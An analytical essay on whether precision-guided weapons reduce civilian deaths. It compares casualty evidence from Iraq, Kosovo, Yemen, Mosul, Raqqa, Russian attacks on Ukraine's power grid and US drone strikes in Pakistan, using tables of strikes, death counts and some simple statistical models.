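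The researchers found that preplanned strikes on fixed targets had apparently killed few civilians. Months earlier, planners had used a computer model to choose the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day for these targets. Crews bombed at night, when fewer people were on the streets, and used delayed fuzes that kept most of the blast inside the building. Mistaken strikes on moving targets had also become rarer. American pilots had bombed several civilian convoys in Yugoslavia, but in Iraq the researchers heard of only one civilian vehicle hit by mistake from the air.

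The United States launched 50 strikes against Iraqi leaders and killed none of its intended targets. Researchers investigated four of the strikes, which killed 42 civilians, or more than ten per strike. The other 46 probably killed fewer on average, because the researchers were looking for places where people had died.

The weapons generally hit where the crews aimed them, but American intelligence often located the leaders by their Thuraya satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 meters. If a caller is equally likely to be anywhere in a circle of that radius, and a 2,000-pound bomb lands exactly at the center, the chance that the caller is within the bomb's 35-meter radius of destruction is (35/100)², or about 12 percent, and a more accurate bomb would not raise it.

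Even so, if each strike had a 12 percent chance of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 1 in 700. The position error can't be the whole explanation, and the most likely additional reason is that many of the leaders were somewhere else. Iraqis who lived near the bombed houses repeatedly told the researchers so. The Pentagon said it had sources besides the phones, but these evidently did not help much.

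Speed made matters worse. American officers praised the short time between a tip and a strike, but a Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command, which ran the war, had not made adequate casualty estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was no time. In August 2003, after the invasion, an Air Force review of similar attacks in Afghanistan reported that no mechanism existed for measuring how well the process worked, so the United States had apparently invaded Iraq without a reliable way to judge its method for hitting leaders.

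The orders did require Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, to personally approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all, according to a New York Times report cited by Conetta. The rule may still have done some good earlier in the process. Planners began with more than 11,000 aim points and dropped many of them, or changed the plan of attack to reduce the expected harm, before submitting the dangerous targets for approval.

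The contrast between the planned strikes and the hunt for leaders supports part of each view. Accurate bombing spared civilians when planners had the time and the wish to use it for that purpose, but not when the attacker had the wrong location. In *Chasing Success*, a history of the US Air Force's efforts to reduce civilian harm, Sewall (2016) similarly argues that the technology made restraint possible, but that the Air Force developed and used it through "conscious choices", mainly out of self-interest. Politicians and commanders had restricted the bombing after civilian deaths in the wars of the 1990s, and the service wanted to keep its freedom to act.

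### Iraq's electricity

The 1991 war has one of the lowest rates in the table, largely because the table counts only direct deaths. The attack on Iraq's power supply was among the most efficient operations of the war. In 1942 American planners set aside 1,728 bombs for one German power station. On the first night of the war in January 1991, cruise missiles short-circuited Iraqi switchyards by scattering carbon filaments over them, and aircraft followed with bombs. When the war ended six weeks later, eleven of the country's twenty main power stations were in ruins and six more were damaged. Electricity output had fallen to about 4 percent of its prewar level.

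Few people died in these attacks. Planners in Riyadh had wanted crews to hit the switchyards and spare the generator halls, which take years to rebuild, so that Iraq could restore its power soon after the war. But many of the wings that flew the missions aimed at the generator halls because standard target guides recommended them. The accuracy of the weapons made the effects of this miscommunication worse.

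Iraq was a largely urban country whose water and sewage systems ran on electricity. When the power failed, treatment plants could not purify enough water, pumping stations stopped, and raw sewage ran into rivers that people drank from. Hospitals could no longer refrigerate vaccines and blood. Gastroenteritis, typhoid and cholera spread through the spring and summer, especially among small children.

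Daponte worked at the US Census Bureau, where her task was to update the estimate of Iraq's population. In 1992 she told a reporter that about 158,000 Iraqis had died in the war and its aftermath. The bureau moved to fire her, then backed down. In a fuller study the next year she raised the total to 205,500:

| Cause, by Daponte's 1993 estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Soldiers killed in the war | 56,000 |
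| Civilians killed directly in the war | 3,500 |
| The uprisings after the war and their suppression | 35,000 |
| Worse health conditions after the war | 111,000 |

By these figures, about 32 people died of illness in the aftermath for each civilian killed directly. The 111,000 is an estimate of excess deaths relative to prewar death rates.

The 111,000 deaths had other causes besides the bombing of power stations. United Nations sanctions, imposed on Iraq in August 1990, kept out spare parts and reduced supplies of food and medicine. The uprisings of March 1991 wrecked hospitals and drove well over a million people from their homes. Nobody can divide the deaths among these causes with any confidence, but even if the power cuts caused only one in ten, they killed about 11,000 people, three times as many as all the direct attacks.

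The estimate is also open to doubt, because excess deaths in Iraq were long disputed. In late 1991 an international team surveyed Iraqi households and found that the death rate among young children had roughly tripled since the war began. It calculated that 46,900 more children than expected had died between January and August. In 1999 UNICEF published surveys, carried out with the Iraqi government, which implied that about half a million more young children had died by 1998 than if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Campaigners against sanctions quoted the number widely.

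Surveys taken after the fall of Saddam Hussein found no such increase over the 1990s. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 results. Their finding is a reason to be cautious about any mortality figure that a government with an interest in the result helped to collect.

It weakens the estimates for 1991 less, because they came from a different survey and covered a much shorter time. If child mortality tripled for eight months and then returned to normal, the five-year average would rise by only about a quarter. A later survey that asked mothers to recall deaths from a decade before could easily miss a rise of that size. Daponte's figure is best read as evidence that indirect deaths far outnumbered direct ones among civilians, though the exact ratio is unknown.

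In 2003 the United States had better weapons than in 1991 and could have blacked out Iraq again, but according to Human Rights Watch, the coalition generally left civilian infrastructure alone. An exception was Nasiriyah, where its attacks on power distribution caused serious suffering. The two wars differed mostly in which targets the coalition chose, and in 2003 it also expected to have to run the country afterwards.

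### What happened on the ground in Kosovo

Bombing can also change how many people the other side kills. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, without sending ground troops, to stop its forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. Williams's master's thesis, *Airstrike-Only Military Interventions and Their Civilian Consequences* (2022), available through the Peace Research Institute Oslo, matched a new dataset of all known NATO strikes with detailed records of where and when civilians suffered violence.

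Violence against civilians rose shortly after the strikes began and again after NATO changed its strategy, but it fell in the municipalities that NATO had recently struck. Strikes were also associated with more violence against civilians after battles and after Yugoslav forces lost troops, which may reflect revenge. Bombing may have hindered the units it hit while provoking or freeing others to kill elsewhere, which would fit all of these patterns.

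The timing of the rise, after the first strikes, is weak evidence that the bombing caused it. NATO governments said Milosevic had planned the offensive in advance and it was already under way, and the international monitors who might have restrained it had left just before the bombing. The local comparison between struck places and others during the same weeks is somewhat better evidence, but NATO did not choose its targets at random.

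The air campaign's effect on killings by Yugoslav forces could have mattered more than the accuracy of its bombs. Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians between March and June 1999, roughly twenty times the number of civilians killed by NATO's bombs. If the campaign increased those killings by 5 percent, it caused about as many civilian deaths indirectly as directly. If it ended them even a few days sooner, it may have saved more people than it killed.

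## The same precise weapons in different hands: Mosul, Raqqa, Yemen and attacks on power grids

In the 1990s only the United States and a few allies could fight an air war largely with guided weapons. By 2015 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could do so too, and Russia was firing accurate cruise missiles into Syria. Comparing these attackers can test the intent view, because they had similar equipment but different aims and rules.

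### Saudi and Emirati aircraft in Syria and Yemen

*A New Autocratic Way of War?* (Bales and Mutschler, 2025) compares two wars that the Saudi and Emirati air forces fought in the same years. In Syria they joined the American-led coalition against Islamic State, used American intelligence, followed American targeting rules and struck mostly military targets. In Yemen they led their own coalition against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that had taken the capital. The Yemen Data Project, a nonprofit that logs air attacks from public reports, counted 25,054 air raids by that coalition between March 2015 and the ceasefire of April 2022. The bombs hit farms, fishing boats, markets, hospitals, wells and water treatment plants.

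Bales and Mutschler believe the coalition meant to make life unbearable in Houthi territory, so that people would leave and the movement would run short of food and recruits. They point out that the raids on civilian sites fell only in the western areas the Houthis controlled. But careless bombing would have produced the same pattern, since the coalition had little reason to bomb land its allies held. The repeated attacks on wells and farms are better evidence of intent, because those places don't look much like military sites.

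Bales and Mutschler say that over a third of the raids hit civilian sites and that 39 percent of the targets could not be identified. Using the same data, the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, puts the shares at about 28 percent civilian, 32 percent military and 39 percent unidentified. Depending on what the unidentified targets were, the civilian share could be from 28 to 67 percent. Among raids with a known target, it was a little under half.

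Bales and Mutschler attribute the difference between the two wars to politics. In a democracy, journalists report dead civilians, voters may turn against the war, and courts and parliaments can ask questions, so leaders have reasons to write strict rules of engagement and enforce them. Autocrats can hide the deaths or justify them on state television. The US-led coalition restrained the Saudi and Emirati pilots for as long as they depended on it. But Bales and Mutschler also argue that commanders would have thought it wasteful to carpet-bomb most of these farms and wells with unguided bombs, and that guided bombs made such attacks worthwhile. This is the expansion view's argument, so by their own account the weapons mattered as well as the government.

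The same air forces fought in both campaigns, but almost everything else differed. In Syria they were junior partners against a distant enemy. In Yemen they were fighting a movement on Saudi Arabia's border that fired missiles at Saudi cities, and they had to find their own targets. The strikes in Syria may have been cleaner because better-informed people chose the targets. Poor planning could also explain some of what happened in Yemen. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, found that in the first weeks some 170 strike aircraft attacked military, political and infrastructure targets with little apparent connection to a strategy.

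The changes over time in attacks on civilians in Yemen are also hard to explain. Bales and Mutschler report that these attacks declined after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, which brought foreign scrutiny, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened. But a truce around the port of Hodeidah began two months after the murder, and the war was already intensifying around the city of Marib when the UN Human Rights Council ended its investigation in October 2021. The changes may reflect foreign pressure, the state of the fighting, or both.

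The coalition had a 14-person team from its main member states to investigate its mistakes. Human Rights Watch examined the team's work after two years and called efforts toward accountability in the war "woefully inadequate". American and British personnel were also present in the Saudi command center, according to the Yemen Data Project's *Saudi Air War 2015-2022*. Neither the investigators nor the foreign personnel controlled the choice of targets, whereas the Americans did in Syria.

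Saudi Arabia resumed its raids on the Houthis in July 2026 and was bombing daily by early September. The United States supplies intelligence but reportedly refused to join the strikes, so the new campaign will show whether Saudi targeting without American command has changed since 2022.

### American strikes on the Houthis

The United States also bombed the Houthis, first under President Biden from January 2024 to January 2025, in response to attacks on ships in the Red Sea. Under President Trump it bombed them for 53 days, from 15 March to 6 May 2025, aiming to eliminate the movement's leadership and organization, according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*. These two campaigns make a better comparison than Syria and Yemen because the enemy, the country and the American arsenal were largely the same.

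The Costs of War Project at Brown University published its own count of the civilian dead in September 2026.

| Who counted | Civilians killed, Biden campaign | Civilians killed, Trump campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | 238 |
| Costs of War Project | 5 | 208 |
| Pentagon | none acknowledged | 153 |

Both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike rose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 930 American strikes in the earlier campaign, under Biden, and Airwars reports more than 1,000 in the later one, under Trump. Combined with the Costs of War Project's death counts, these figures give about one death for every 190 strikes under Biden and one for every five under Trump, a nearly fortyfold increase. The Yemen Data Project groups attacks differently and counts only 339 strikes in the later campaign, which it says was more than in the entire earlier one. Its figures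 imply that deaths per strike rose at most elevenfold.

Two attacks caused much of the difference. On 17 April 2025 the United States bombed the fuel port of Ras Isa, killing mostly port workers, and on 28 April it hit a migrant detention center in Saada. In an August 2026 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that the first attack had killed 80 civilians and the second 68, and that a third strike, on a house in Sanaa, had killed five. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the only comparable American admission in recent history concerns a strike on Mosul in 2017. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for the Ras Isa and Saada attacks to be investigated as possible war crimes.

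The Pentagon's total may grow. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and it accepts a case when it judges that a strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians (Al-Monitor (2026)). Without the attacks on the port and the detention center, the Yemen Data Project's count is still about 86 dead, four times as many as in the Biden campaign, which lasted seven times as long.

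The Americans intended to hit the port, so deaths probably rose because of what they chose to attack and how much they checked first. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed blames Hegseth for cutting the Pentagon's civilian protection staff and pushing out senior military lawyers. Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee, has political reasons to say so, but Hegseth has been open about wanting looser rules. A former Pentagon official quoted by Middle East Eye blamed the pace of the strikes and the lack of partners on the ground. The pace is the more likely of these two causes, because the Americans had no ground partners in the earlier campaign either.

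The American record fits poorly with Bales and Mutschler's argument. The Yemen Data Project (2025) reports an average of 0.76 civilians killed or injured per Saudi-led raid and 2.07 per American strike in 2025. A Saudi-led raid could include anything from a couple of air strikes to several dozen, so the gap per bomb may be wider. Survivors and witnesses told the Yemeni rights group Mwatana, for its report *Deaths and Human Costs*, that the American attacks had killed more civilians than Saudi and Emirati attacks on many of the same sites.

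The Saudi-led campaign still did far more harm in total. Its 25,054 raids killed or injured about 19,000 civilians (0.76 per raid), while the American campaign killed or injured about 700. Neither figure includes indirect deaths. The UN Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 60 percent of them indirect. The bombing contributed to these indirect deaths, as did the ground war, the blockade and the collapse of the economy.

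### Do institutions explain restraint?

Bales and Mutschler reply that democracies can become less democratic. They argue that weaker checks on the executive under Netanyahu and Trump have reduced the consequences both governments face for civilian deaths. They note that V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, has downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. They say democratic decline "may help explain" the scale of harm in Gaza, alongside the dense terrain and the trauma of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

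The theory risks becoming untestable if researchers look for democratic decline only after a democracy has killed many civilians, because they will usually find some. A fair test would measure the state of the courts, press and parliament before a war and use it to predict the rules of engagement. Israel loosened its rules within days of the Hamas attack, much faster than its institutions were changing. That fits the idea that shock and fear weaken restraint, which Downes's theory of desperate governments also implies.

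Terrain and enemy do not explain Gaza well either. Israel fought Hamas in the same crowded territory in 2014, using guided bombs against fighters who already had tunnels. UN investigators counted 1,462 Palestinian civilians killed in that war, and the war that began in 2023 has killed many times more. V-Dem rated Israel a liberal democracy in 2014, so the comparison is consistent with Bales and Mutschler's account, but Israel's war aims were also much larger in 2023.

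Armed groups that don't answer to voters have also used accurate weapons against civilians. *The Impact of Precision Strike Technology* (Mutschler, Bales and Meininghaus, 2024) found that Islamic State and the Houthis used them both to hold territory and to attack civilians and infrastructure. This is what the theory predicts, but the Islamic State case is weak evidence for it because almost any theory would predict the same.

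The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that harm can change greatly when governments change their rules and aims, even if the weapons stay the same. The form of government influences which rules they set, but the United States changed its approach to Yemen in two months under the same constitution.

### The two halves of Mosul

The rules changed during the battle for Mosul. Iraqi troops with American-led air support retook the half of the city east of the Tigris from Islamic State between October 2016 and January 2017, and the western half between February and July 2017.

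Iraq's elite Counter-Terrorism Service led the fighting in eastern Mosul, clearing it house by house under orders to limit civilian deaths. Senior American commanders had to approve every coalition strike. By the end, the service had lost about three quarters of its fighting strength. In December 2016 the coalition allowed lower-ranking commanders to call in strikes. It also slightly raised the number of civilian deaths they could risk without asking a senior officer, which had been zero. In the west the Federal Police, a much less disciplined force, led the attack with heavy air and artillery support. One policeman said nobody had told him whom he could shoot. The aim had also changed from driving Islamic State out to surrounding and killing all its fighters, and commanders rejected a plan to leave them an escape route into the desert.

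In March 2018 researchers surveyed 1,458 residents on both sides of the river and matched their answers with satellite images of damaged buildings. People in the west were 8 percentage points more likely to report that someone in their household had died in the battle. They were also more likely to expect Iraqi forces to kill civilians in a future war, even compared with people in the east who had suffered similar losses. Residents evidently judged the forces by how and why they fought as well as by the damage.

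The survey is good evidence that the changes together made the battle deadlier for civilians, but it cannot isolate the effect of the looser rules, because the troops, the weapons and the aim changed at about the same time. The streets in the west of the city were also narrower, which pushed ground forces toward unguided rockets and mortars. The reported deaths include those caused by Islamic State, which used residents as human shields.

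The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal have evidence that comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. They were documenting air strikes in East Mosul when the approval rules loosened, and Gopal told Airwars that the number of cases changed "like night and day" within 15 days. The area and the coalition aircraft stayed the same. But the Iraqi offensive there also resumed in late December after a pause, so some of the increase probably came from heavier fighting.

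For the later months, Airwars' *Death in the city* (2018) gives the number of munitions the coalition fired at Mosul and the minimum number of civilian deaths that local reports attributed to the coalition. The number of deaths per munition is a rough measure of harm.

| 2017 | Coalition munitions | Alleged civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | 1,308 | 24 |
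| April | 3,400 | 743 | 22 |
| May | 3,400 | 740 | 22 |
| June | about 4,100 | about 870 | 21 |
| July | 1,113 | 796 | 72 |

From March to June the number of deaths per munition barely changed, so total deaths rose and fell with the volume of fire. In July the rate tripled, as the last Islamic State fighters held out among trapped families in the densely built Old City. Part of that jump may be an error, since it was hard to tell which force had fired into such a small area. Airwars itself attributes far fewer deaths to the coalition, between 1,066 and 1,579 for the whole battle, or about 37 to 54 for every thousand of its 29,000 munitions. That is still higher than the 22 per thousand weapons in Kosovo in 1999, when only a third of the weapons were guided, although the Mosul figure includes artillery shells.

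The worst single strike followed accepted practice for sparing civilians. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft attacked two snipers on a roof in Mosul with one 500-pound bomb, fuzed to explode inside the building. The building collapsed on the people sheltering in it, and the United States acknowledged that at least 105 civilians had died. Delayed fuzes had protected people in the street in 2003, but they do not protect people inside the building that is hit.

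### Raqqa

The American-led coalition's next target was Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, where the assault began in June 2017. Airwars had already publicized the civilian deaths at Mosul, but the bombardment of Raqqa was heavier relative to the city's size and the length of the battle. The BBC journalist Quentin Sommerville told Airwars that air strikes and artillery had mostly been a last resort in Mosul but seemed to be the first resort in Raqqa.

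A 2022 RAND report commissioned by the Pentagon found that 60 to 80 percent of Raqqa was uninhabitable by the end of the battle and that its structural damage was the densest of any city in Syria, according to AFP's *US could have done more to limit civilian toll in Raqqa battle* (2022). About 11,000 buildings were damaged or destroyed, including eight hospitals and more than 40 schools. Estimates of the number of civilians killed by the coalition ranged from 744 to 1,600, while the Pentagon had accepted 178.

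RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, from commanders and pilots to aid workers, and read strike logs and after-action reports. *Civilian Casualties*, an essay about the study reprinted by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, describes their findings. American troops were under clear orders to protect civilians, and RAND did not accuse them of breaking the laws of war. But the vast majority of air strikes were unplanned. The coalition's partners on the ground, the lightly armed and mostly Kurdish Syrian Democratic Forces, called for strikes when snipers pinned them down, and planners often had only minutes to look for civilians. The planners had few informants in the city, and drones could not see into basements. The Syrian fighters were short of men and often preferred bringing down a whole building to searching it for one sniper. Civilians could not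 easily leave because the coalition had surrounded the city.

It is only partly true that guided bombs ruined Raqqa, as people sometimes say. About 95 percent of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped over the whole campaign were guided, but most of the artillery shells fired into Raqqa apparently were not. An American military adviser said that the Marines had fired 30,000 rounds in five months, more than the 20,000 or so weapons of all kinds that the coalition reported. Amnesty International puts the margin of error of unguided shells at more than 100 meters. If half of the shells land within roughly that distance of the aim point, only about 3 percent land within 20 meters of it. A coalition spokesperson told NPR that the coalition used guided shells, accurate to within 3 meters, when they were "available and appropriate", but did not say what share of the shells were guided (WJCT's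 *Amnesty Criticizes U.S.-Led Coalition’s ‘Indiscriminate’ Actions In Raqqa*). Deptula, usually an advocate of air power, called the use of artillery in a city "insane".

More guided weapons would probably have saved some people in Raqqa, but they would not have saved people inside buildings that the coalition meant to destroy. Airwars' *Credibility Gap* (2018) found that most civilians reliably reported killed in Mosul and Raqqa died when buildings were damaged or collapsed. The share of British strikes aimed at buildings rose from 32 percent in East Mosul to 63 percent in Raqqa, yet Britain reported no civilian deaths in either battle. Post-strike video shows a car driving into the blast but not a family under rubble, so official counts miss the most common kind of civilian death in cities.

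RAND concluded that the United States should be ready to send more soldiers into such a battle and accept more risk, because soldiers on the spot know more about who is in a building. Meilinger, by contrast, wants governments to keep their own troops off the ground. The fighting in East Mosul supports RAND's view, but the Counter-Terrorism Service's losses show how dangerous following that advice can be for soldiers.

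Airwars also compared the coalition with Russia, which bombed other Syrian cities in the same years. Only about 5 percent of Russian munitions were guided, and Russian and Syrian aircraft repeatedly hit hospitals. Local monitors blamed Russia for at least 7,000 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated that the coalition had killed between 6,250 and 9,600. Airwars concludes that population density and the intensity of the bombing determine civilian harm in cities, and that precision alone does not reduce it. The totals are too weak to support that conclusion, because they are not adjusted for the number of bombs dropped and were compiled to different standards. Airwars reached the coalition's figure after setting aside weak claims from about 25,000 alleged deaths. The totals do show that a force with accurate weapons and orders to avoid killing civilians can still kill thousands of them if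 it attacks defended cities with enough firepower.

### Attacks on power grids

Accurate weapons have also let attackers harm a city's people without hitting them. Since October 2022, Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones. Bales and Mutschler describe a cruise missile that destroyed a substation in Mykolaiv and left the surrounding apartment blocks standing but without heat, light or water. They see the residents as the real target.

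Substations are vulnerable because they stay in one place and depend on large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. If an attacker has to land a warhead within 20 meters of a transformer, the CEP formula gives a missile with a CEP of 10 meters a 94 percent chance of success. A weapon with a CEP of 500 meters would succeed about once in 900 attempts. A 90 percent chance of at least one hit with that weapon would take roughly 2,000 launches, and nearly all of the warheads would land in the surrounding neighborhoods. Before accurate missiles, a distant attacker had to bomb much of a city to black it out this way. Accuracy therefore reduces the immediate deaths from each attack and makes hundreds of attacks practical.

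The Ukrainian government said that by June 2024 the country had lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity to a few months of Russian strikes, equal to half its peak consumption the previous winter. That September the International Energy Agency warned that Ukraine could fall short by as much as 6 gigawatts in the coming winter, about a third of expected peak demand. Russia says the grid serves Ukraine's military, which is partly true. In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over the campaign. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive compared with any military advantage.

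Democracies have also attacked power supplies. The United States did so in Iraq in 1991, and in 1999 NATO aircraft blacked out most of Serbia by dropping carbon filaments on its switchyards, then bombed parts of the grid. The filaments caused short circuits that engineers could clear within a day or so, so an attacker who only wants to interrupt an army's power for a night can choose a weapon that does little lasting damage. Russia has instead chosen to destroy equipment that Ukraine cannot quickly replace. It has attacked the same plants and substations year after year as crews repaired them, and has timed many of the attacks for the cold months.

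## Drone strikes and civilians in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Ukraine

Russia's missile crews attack substations whose positions they have known for years. Armed drones are better suited to attacking people, because their crews can watch a person for hours before deciding whether to fire. On the protective view, this should save lives, because the crew can check who someone is, wait until they are away from their family, and hold fire if a child appears.

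American crews had these advantages in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but their strikes still killed civilians. In Ukraine, Russian operators have used drone cameras to pick out and chase civilians.

### How crews check a target

American forces need "positive identification" before they attack, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful one. According to Just Security, if nobody on the ground can see the target, the rules may require two separate signs, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. The crew must then keep the person in view until the strike. If they lose sight of the person, they must repeat the identification.

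Long observation also shows who comes and goes, a pattern analysts call the pattern of life. Planners normally estimate how many people are in a building from its type and the time of day, but with a pattern of life they can count them instead. During the attack, a second drone can look for passers-by while the first aims.

A drone's camera shows behavior much better than it shows identity. In the early years the United States often attacked people in Pakistan because they behaved like militants, without knowing who they were. Officials called these attacks "signature strikes". The evidence could be as thin as young men doing jumping jacks at a suspected training camp, according to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021).

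### Who died in Pakistan

The CIA used drones to attack militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, from 2004 to 2018. The United States published almost nothing about individual strikes, so most estimates come from outside groups that collect press reports. The two groups quoted most often are the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, and New America, a Washington think tank.

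The table covers the Bush years, the two busiest years of the campaign, and the first two full years after President Obama announced a stricter standard. The Bureau's yearly figures come from *The Bush Years*, *Pakistan: Reported US strikes 2010* and its 2011 counterpart, and the Bureau's annual reports. The Bureau's final totals are in Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan*.

| Period | Strikes, Bureau | Strikes, New America | Civilians killed, Bureau | Civilians killed, New America | Civilian share of deaths, Bureau | Civilian share of deaths, New America |
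|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–08 | 51 | 46 | 167–332 | 129 | 50% | 27–41% |
| 2010 | 128 | 122 | 89–197 | 16 | 15% | 2–7% |
| 2011 | 75 | 70 | 52–152 | 62 | 20% | 12–19% |
| 2014 | 25 | 22 | 0–2 | 0 | under 1% | 0% |
| 2015 | 13 | 10 | 2–5 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Whole campaign | 430 | 409 | 424–969 | 288 | 21% | 9–18% |

The Bureau's shares use the midpoints of its ranges, and its first row includes two strikes in January 2009. New America lists some of the dead as "unknown", and its higher percentages count all the unknowns as civilians.

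The groups tracking the strikes mostly agree on how many there were but not on who the dead were. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US drone strikes in Pakistan* lists a strike if at least two credible sources reported it, and gives the lowest and highest death tolls in those reports. If one newspaper calls four dead men militants and another calls them villagers, the range for civilians is zero to four. New America gives a single figure and can list such men as "unknown". The Bureau also used court papers, leaked documents and field investigations, which tend to identify civilians whom the first news reports missed.

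The American government and the Bureau also roughly agree on total deaths but not on how many were civilians. For strikes outside declared war zones from 2009 to 2015, the White House gave a minimum of 2,436 deaths and the Bureau 2,753, according to Airwars. The government said that 64 to 116 of the dead were civilians, while the Bureau found 380 to 801. The New York Times reported that officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved otherwise, which would explain much of the gap.

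Witnesses on the other side also had reasons to mislead. In January 2006 missiles hit a compound in Damadola where the CIA expected to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader. The journalist Pir Zubair Shah counted 13 graves there, but villagers would name only seven of the dead, all women and children. A Pakistani official later told Shah that foreigners had been present and that Zawahiri had left before the attack. The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People* notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban exploited civilian deaths and denied losing commanders.

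Video of a strike doesn't always settle disputes about how many people died. A leaked Pakistani document recorded ten deaths in a 2012 attack on Abu Yahya al-Libi, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command. The CIA showed politicians footage of the strike in which only one person died. Both accounts could be accurate if the footage covered only part of the attack.

A single strike can also distort the shares. In October 2006 missiles destroyed a religious school in Bajaur and killed 80 to 82 civilians, most of them children, by the Bureau's count. Without that strike, the civilian share for the Bush years falls from 50 to 40 percent.

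### Safer strikes and more of them

Drone strikes killed far fewer civilians per strike under Obama than under Bush, but there were many more strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 357 from Obama's inauguration to the end of 2014, seven times as many as under Bush. Its figures imply that civilian deaths per strike fell by about three quarters, from 3.3–6.5 under Bush to 0.7–1.8 under Obama. Total civilian deaths still rose, from 167–332 to 249–627. Yearly deaths rose less, from roughly 36–72 to 42–105, because Obama's strikes covered about six years and Bush's less than five.

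This is one of the few cases in which strike volume and harm per strike are known well enough to multiply, and up to 2014 the rise in volume outweighed the fall in harm per strike. There are also signs that a shortage of drones had kept the CIA from striking as often as it wanted. In 2006 the agency at times had only three working Predator drones for Pakistan, while the head of its counterterrorism center was already arguing for attacks on al-Qaeda "at a pace they could not absorb", according to a Washington Post profile that the Bureau quotes. By 2011 the CIA had about 30 drones in the region.

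Obama later said of drone strikes that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". Raman and colleagues describe this as a moral hazard, since officials could order a strike without risking American lives. They also quote the common view in Washington that drones were the "least bad option" against militants in places where the United States could not easily send troops. Drones added deaths if the alternative was to leave the militants alone, but they may have prevented some if the alternative was a Pakistani ground offensive or a raid by American soldiers.

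The expansion view fits the later years badly. Strikes fell from 128 in 2010 to 13 in 2015, although drones were getting better and more plentiful. The Bureau suggests several reasons in *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016). The Pakistani army's offensive had pushed militants into Afghanistan, so the CIA may have run out of targets. The US also needed the drones for other wars, and a disastrous strike in January 2015 had drawn scrutiny to the agency. Strikes had also stopped for almost six months from December 2013 while Pakistan tried to negotiate with the Taliban.

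### Did "near certainty" save lives?

In May 2013 Obama announced that the United States would strike outside active war zones only if the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and capture was infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilian would die or be injured. Previously, they had needed only reasonable certainty.

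Bennett-Jones (2015), a consultant to the Bureau, counted 371 strikes in Pakistan before the speech, which killed 416 to 953 civilians, and 42 strikes after it, which killed at most six. But strikes had already been getting safer for civilians for some time, so this comparison is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

Raman and colleagues tried to isolate its effect. Their interviews with Obama-era officials indicated that the government had begun applying the standard long before the speech, in about July 2011. Using the Bureau's data, they added up civilian deaths for each month and fitted one trend line to the months before that date and another to the months after. In simplified form, their model is:

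y = α + βD + f(t) + ε

Here y is the number of civilian deaths in a month, α is a constant, f(t) is the trend over time, and ε is whatever the trend does not explain. D is 0 before July 2011 and 1 from then on, so β measures how far the line jumps at the cutoff. If nothing else changed abruptly that month, the jump should be the effect of the new standard. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

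| Outcome | Jump, using the nearest 16–22 months | p-value | Jump, using 48 months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 | 0.07 | −8.5 | 0.14 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.1 | 0.23 |
| Combatants as a share of the dead | +20 points | 0.09 | +12 points | 0.15 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a jump at least this large if the standard had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The table gives the p-values from the most cautious of the paper's three methods. Some of the other estimates have p-values below 0.05. Raman and colleagues also calculate that the standard prevented 320 civilian deaths, assuming that later strikes would otherwise have been about as deadly as Obama's earlier ones.

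Most of the fall in civilian deaths came from fewer deaths per strike. Their summary figures show 5.2 strikes a month before July 2011 and 3.2 after it, while civilian deaths per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.5. If only the number of strikes had changed, civilian deaths would have fallen from about 12 a month to about 7. If only deaths per strike had changed, they would have fallen to about 3 a month. They actually fell to 1.7.

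It is much less clear whether the new standard caused this. Raman and colleagues confirmed their cutoff by searching the same data for the date when deaths departed from the trend. A date chosen partly because deaths dropped then will tend to show a drop. The interviews are independent evidence, but the officials interviewed were describing the success of their own policy.

The cutoff also comes shortly after a deadly strike. On 17 March 2011 a drone fired two missiles at a meeting of tribal elders in Datta Khel. Villagers told the Associated Press that 38 civilians or tribal policemen had died. The method gives most weight to the months closest to the cutoff, and by a rough calculation this strike accounts for around five of the 12 deaths a month that the policy supposedly prevented. Officials often tighten rules after an unusually bad event, and the following months would probably have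 been better even without new rules.

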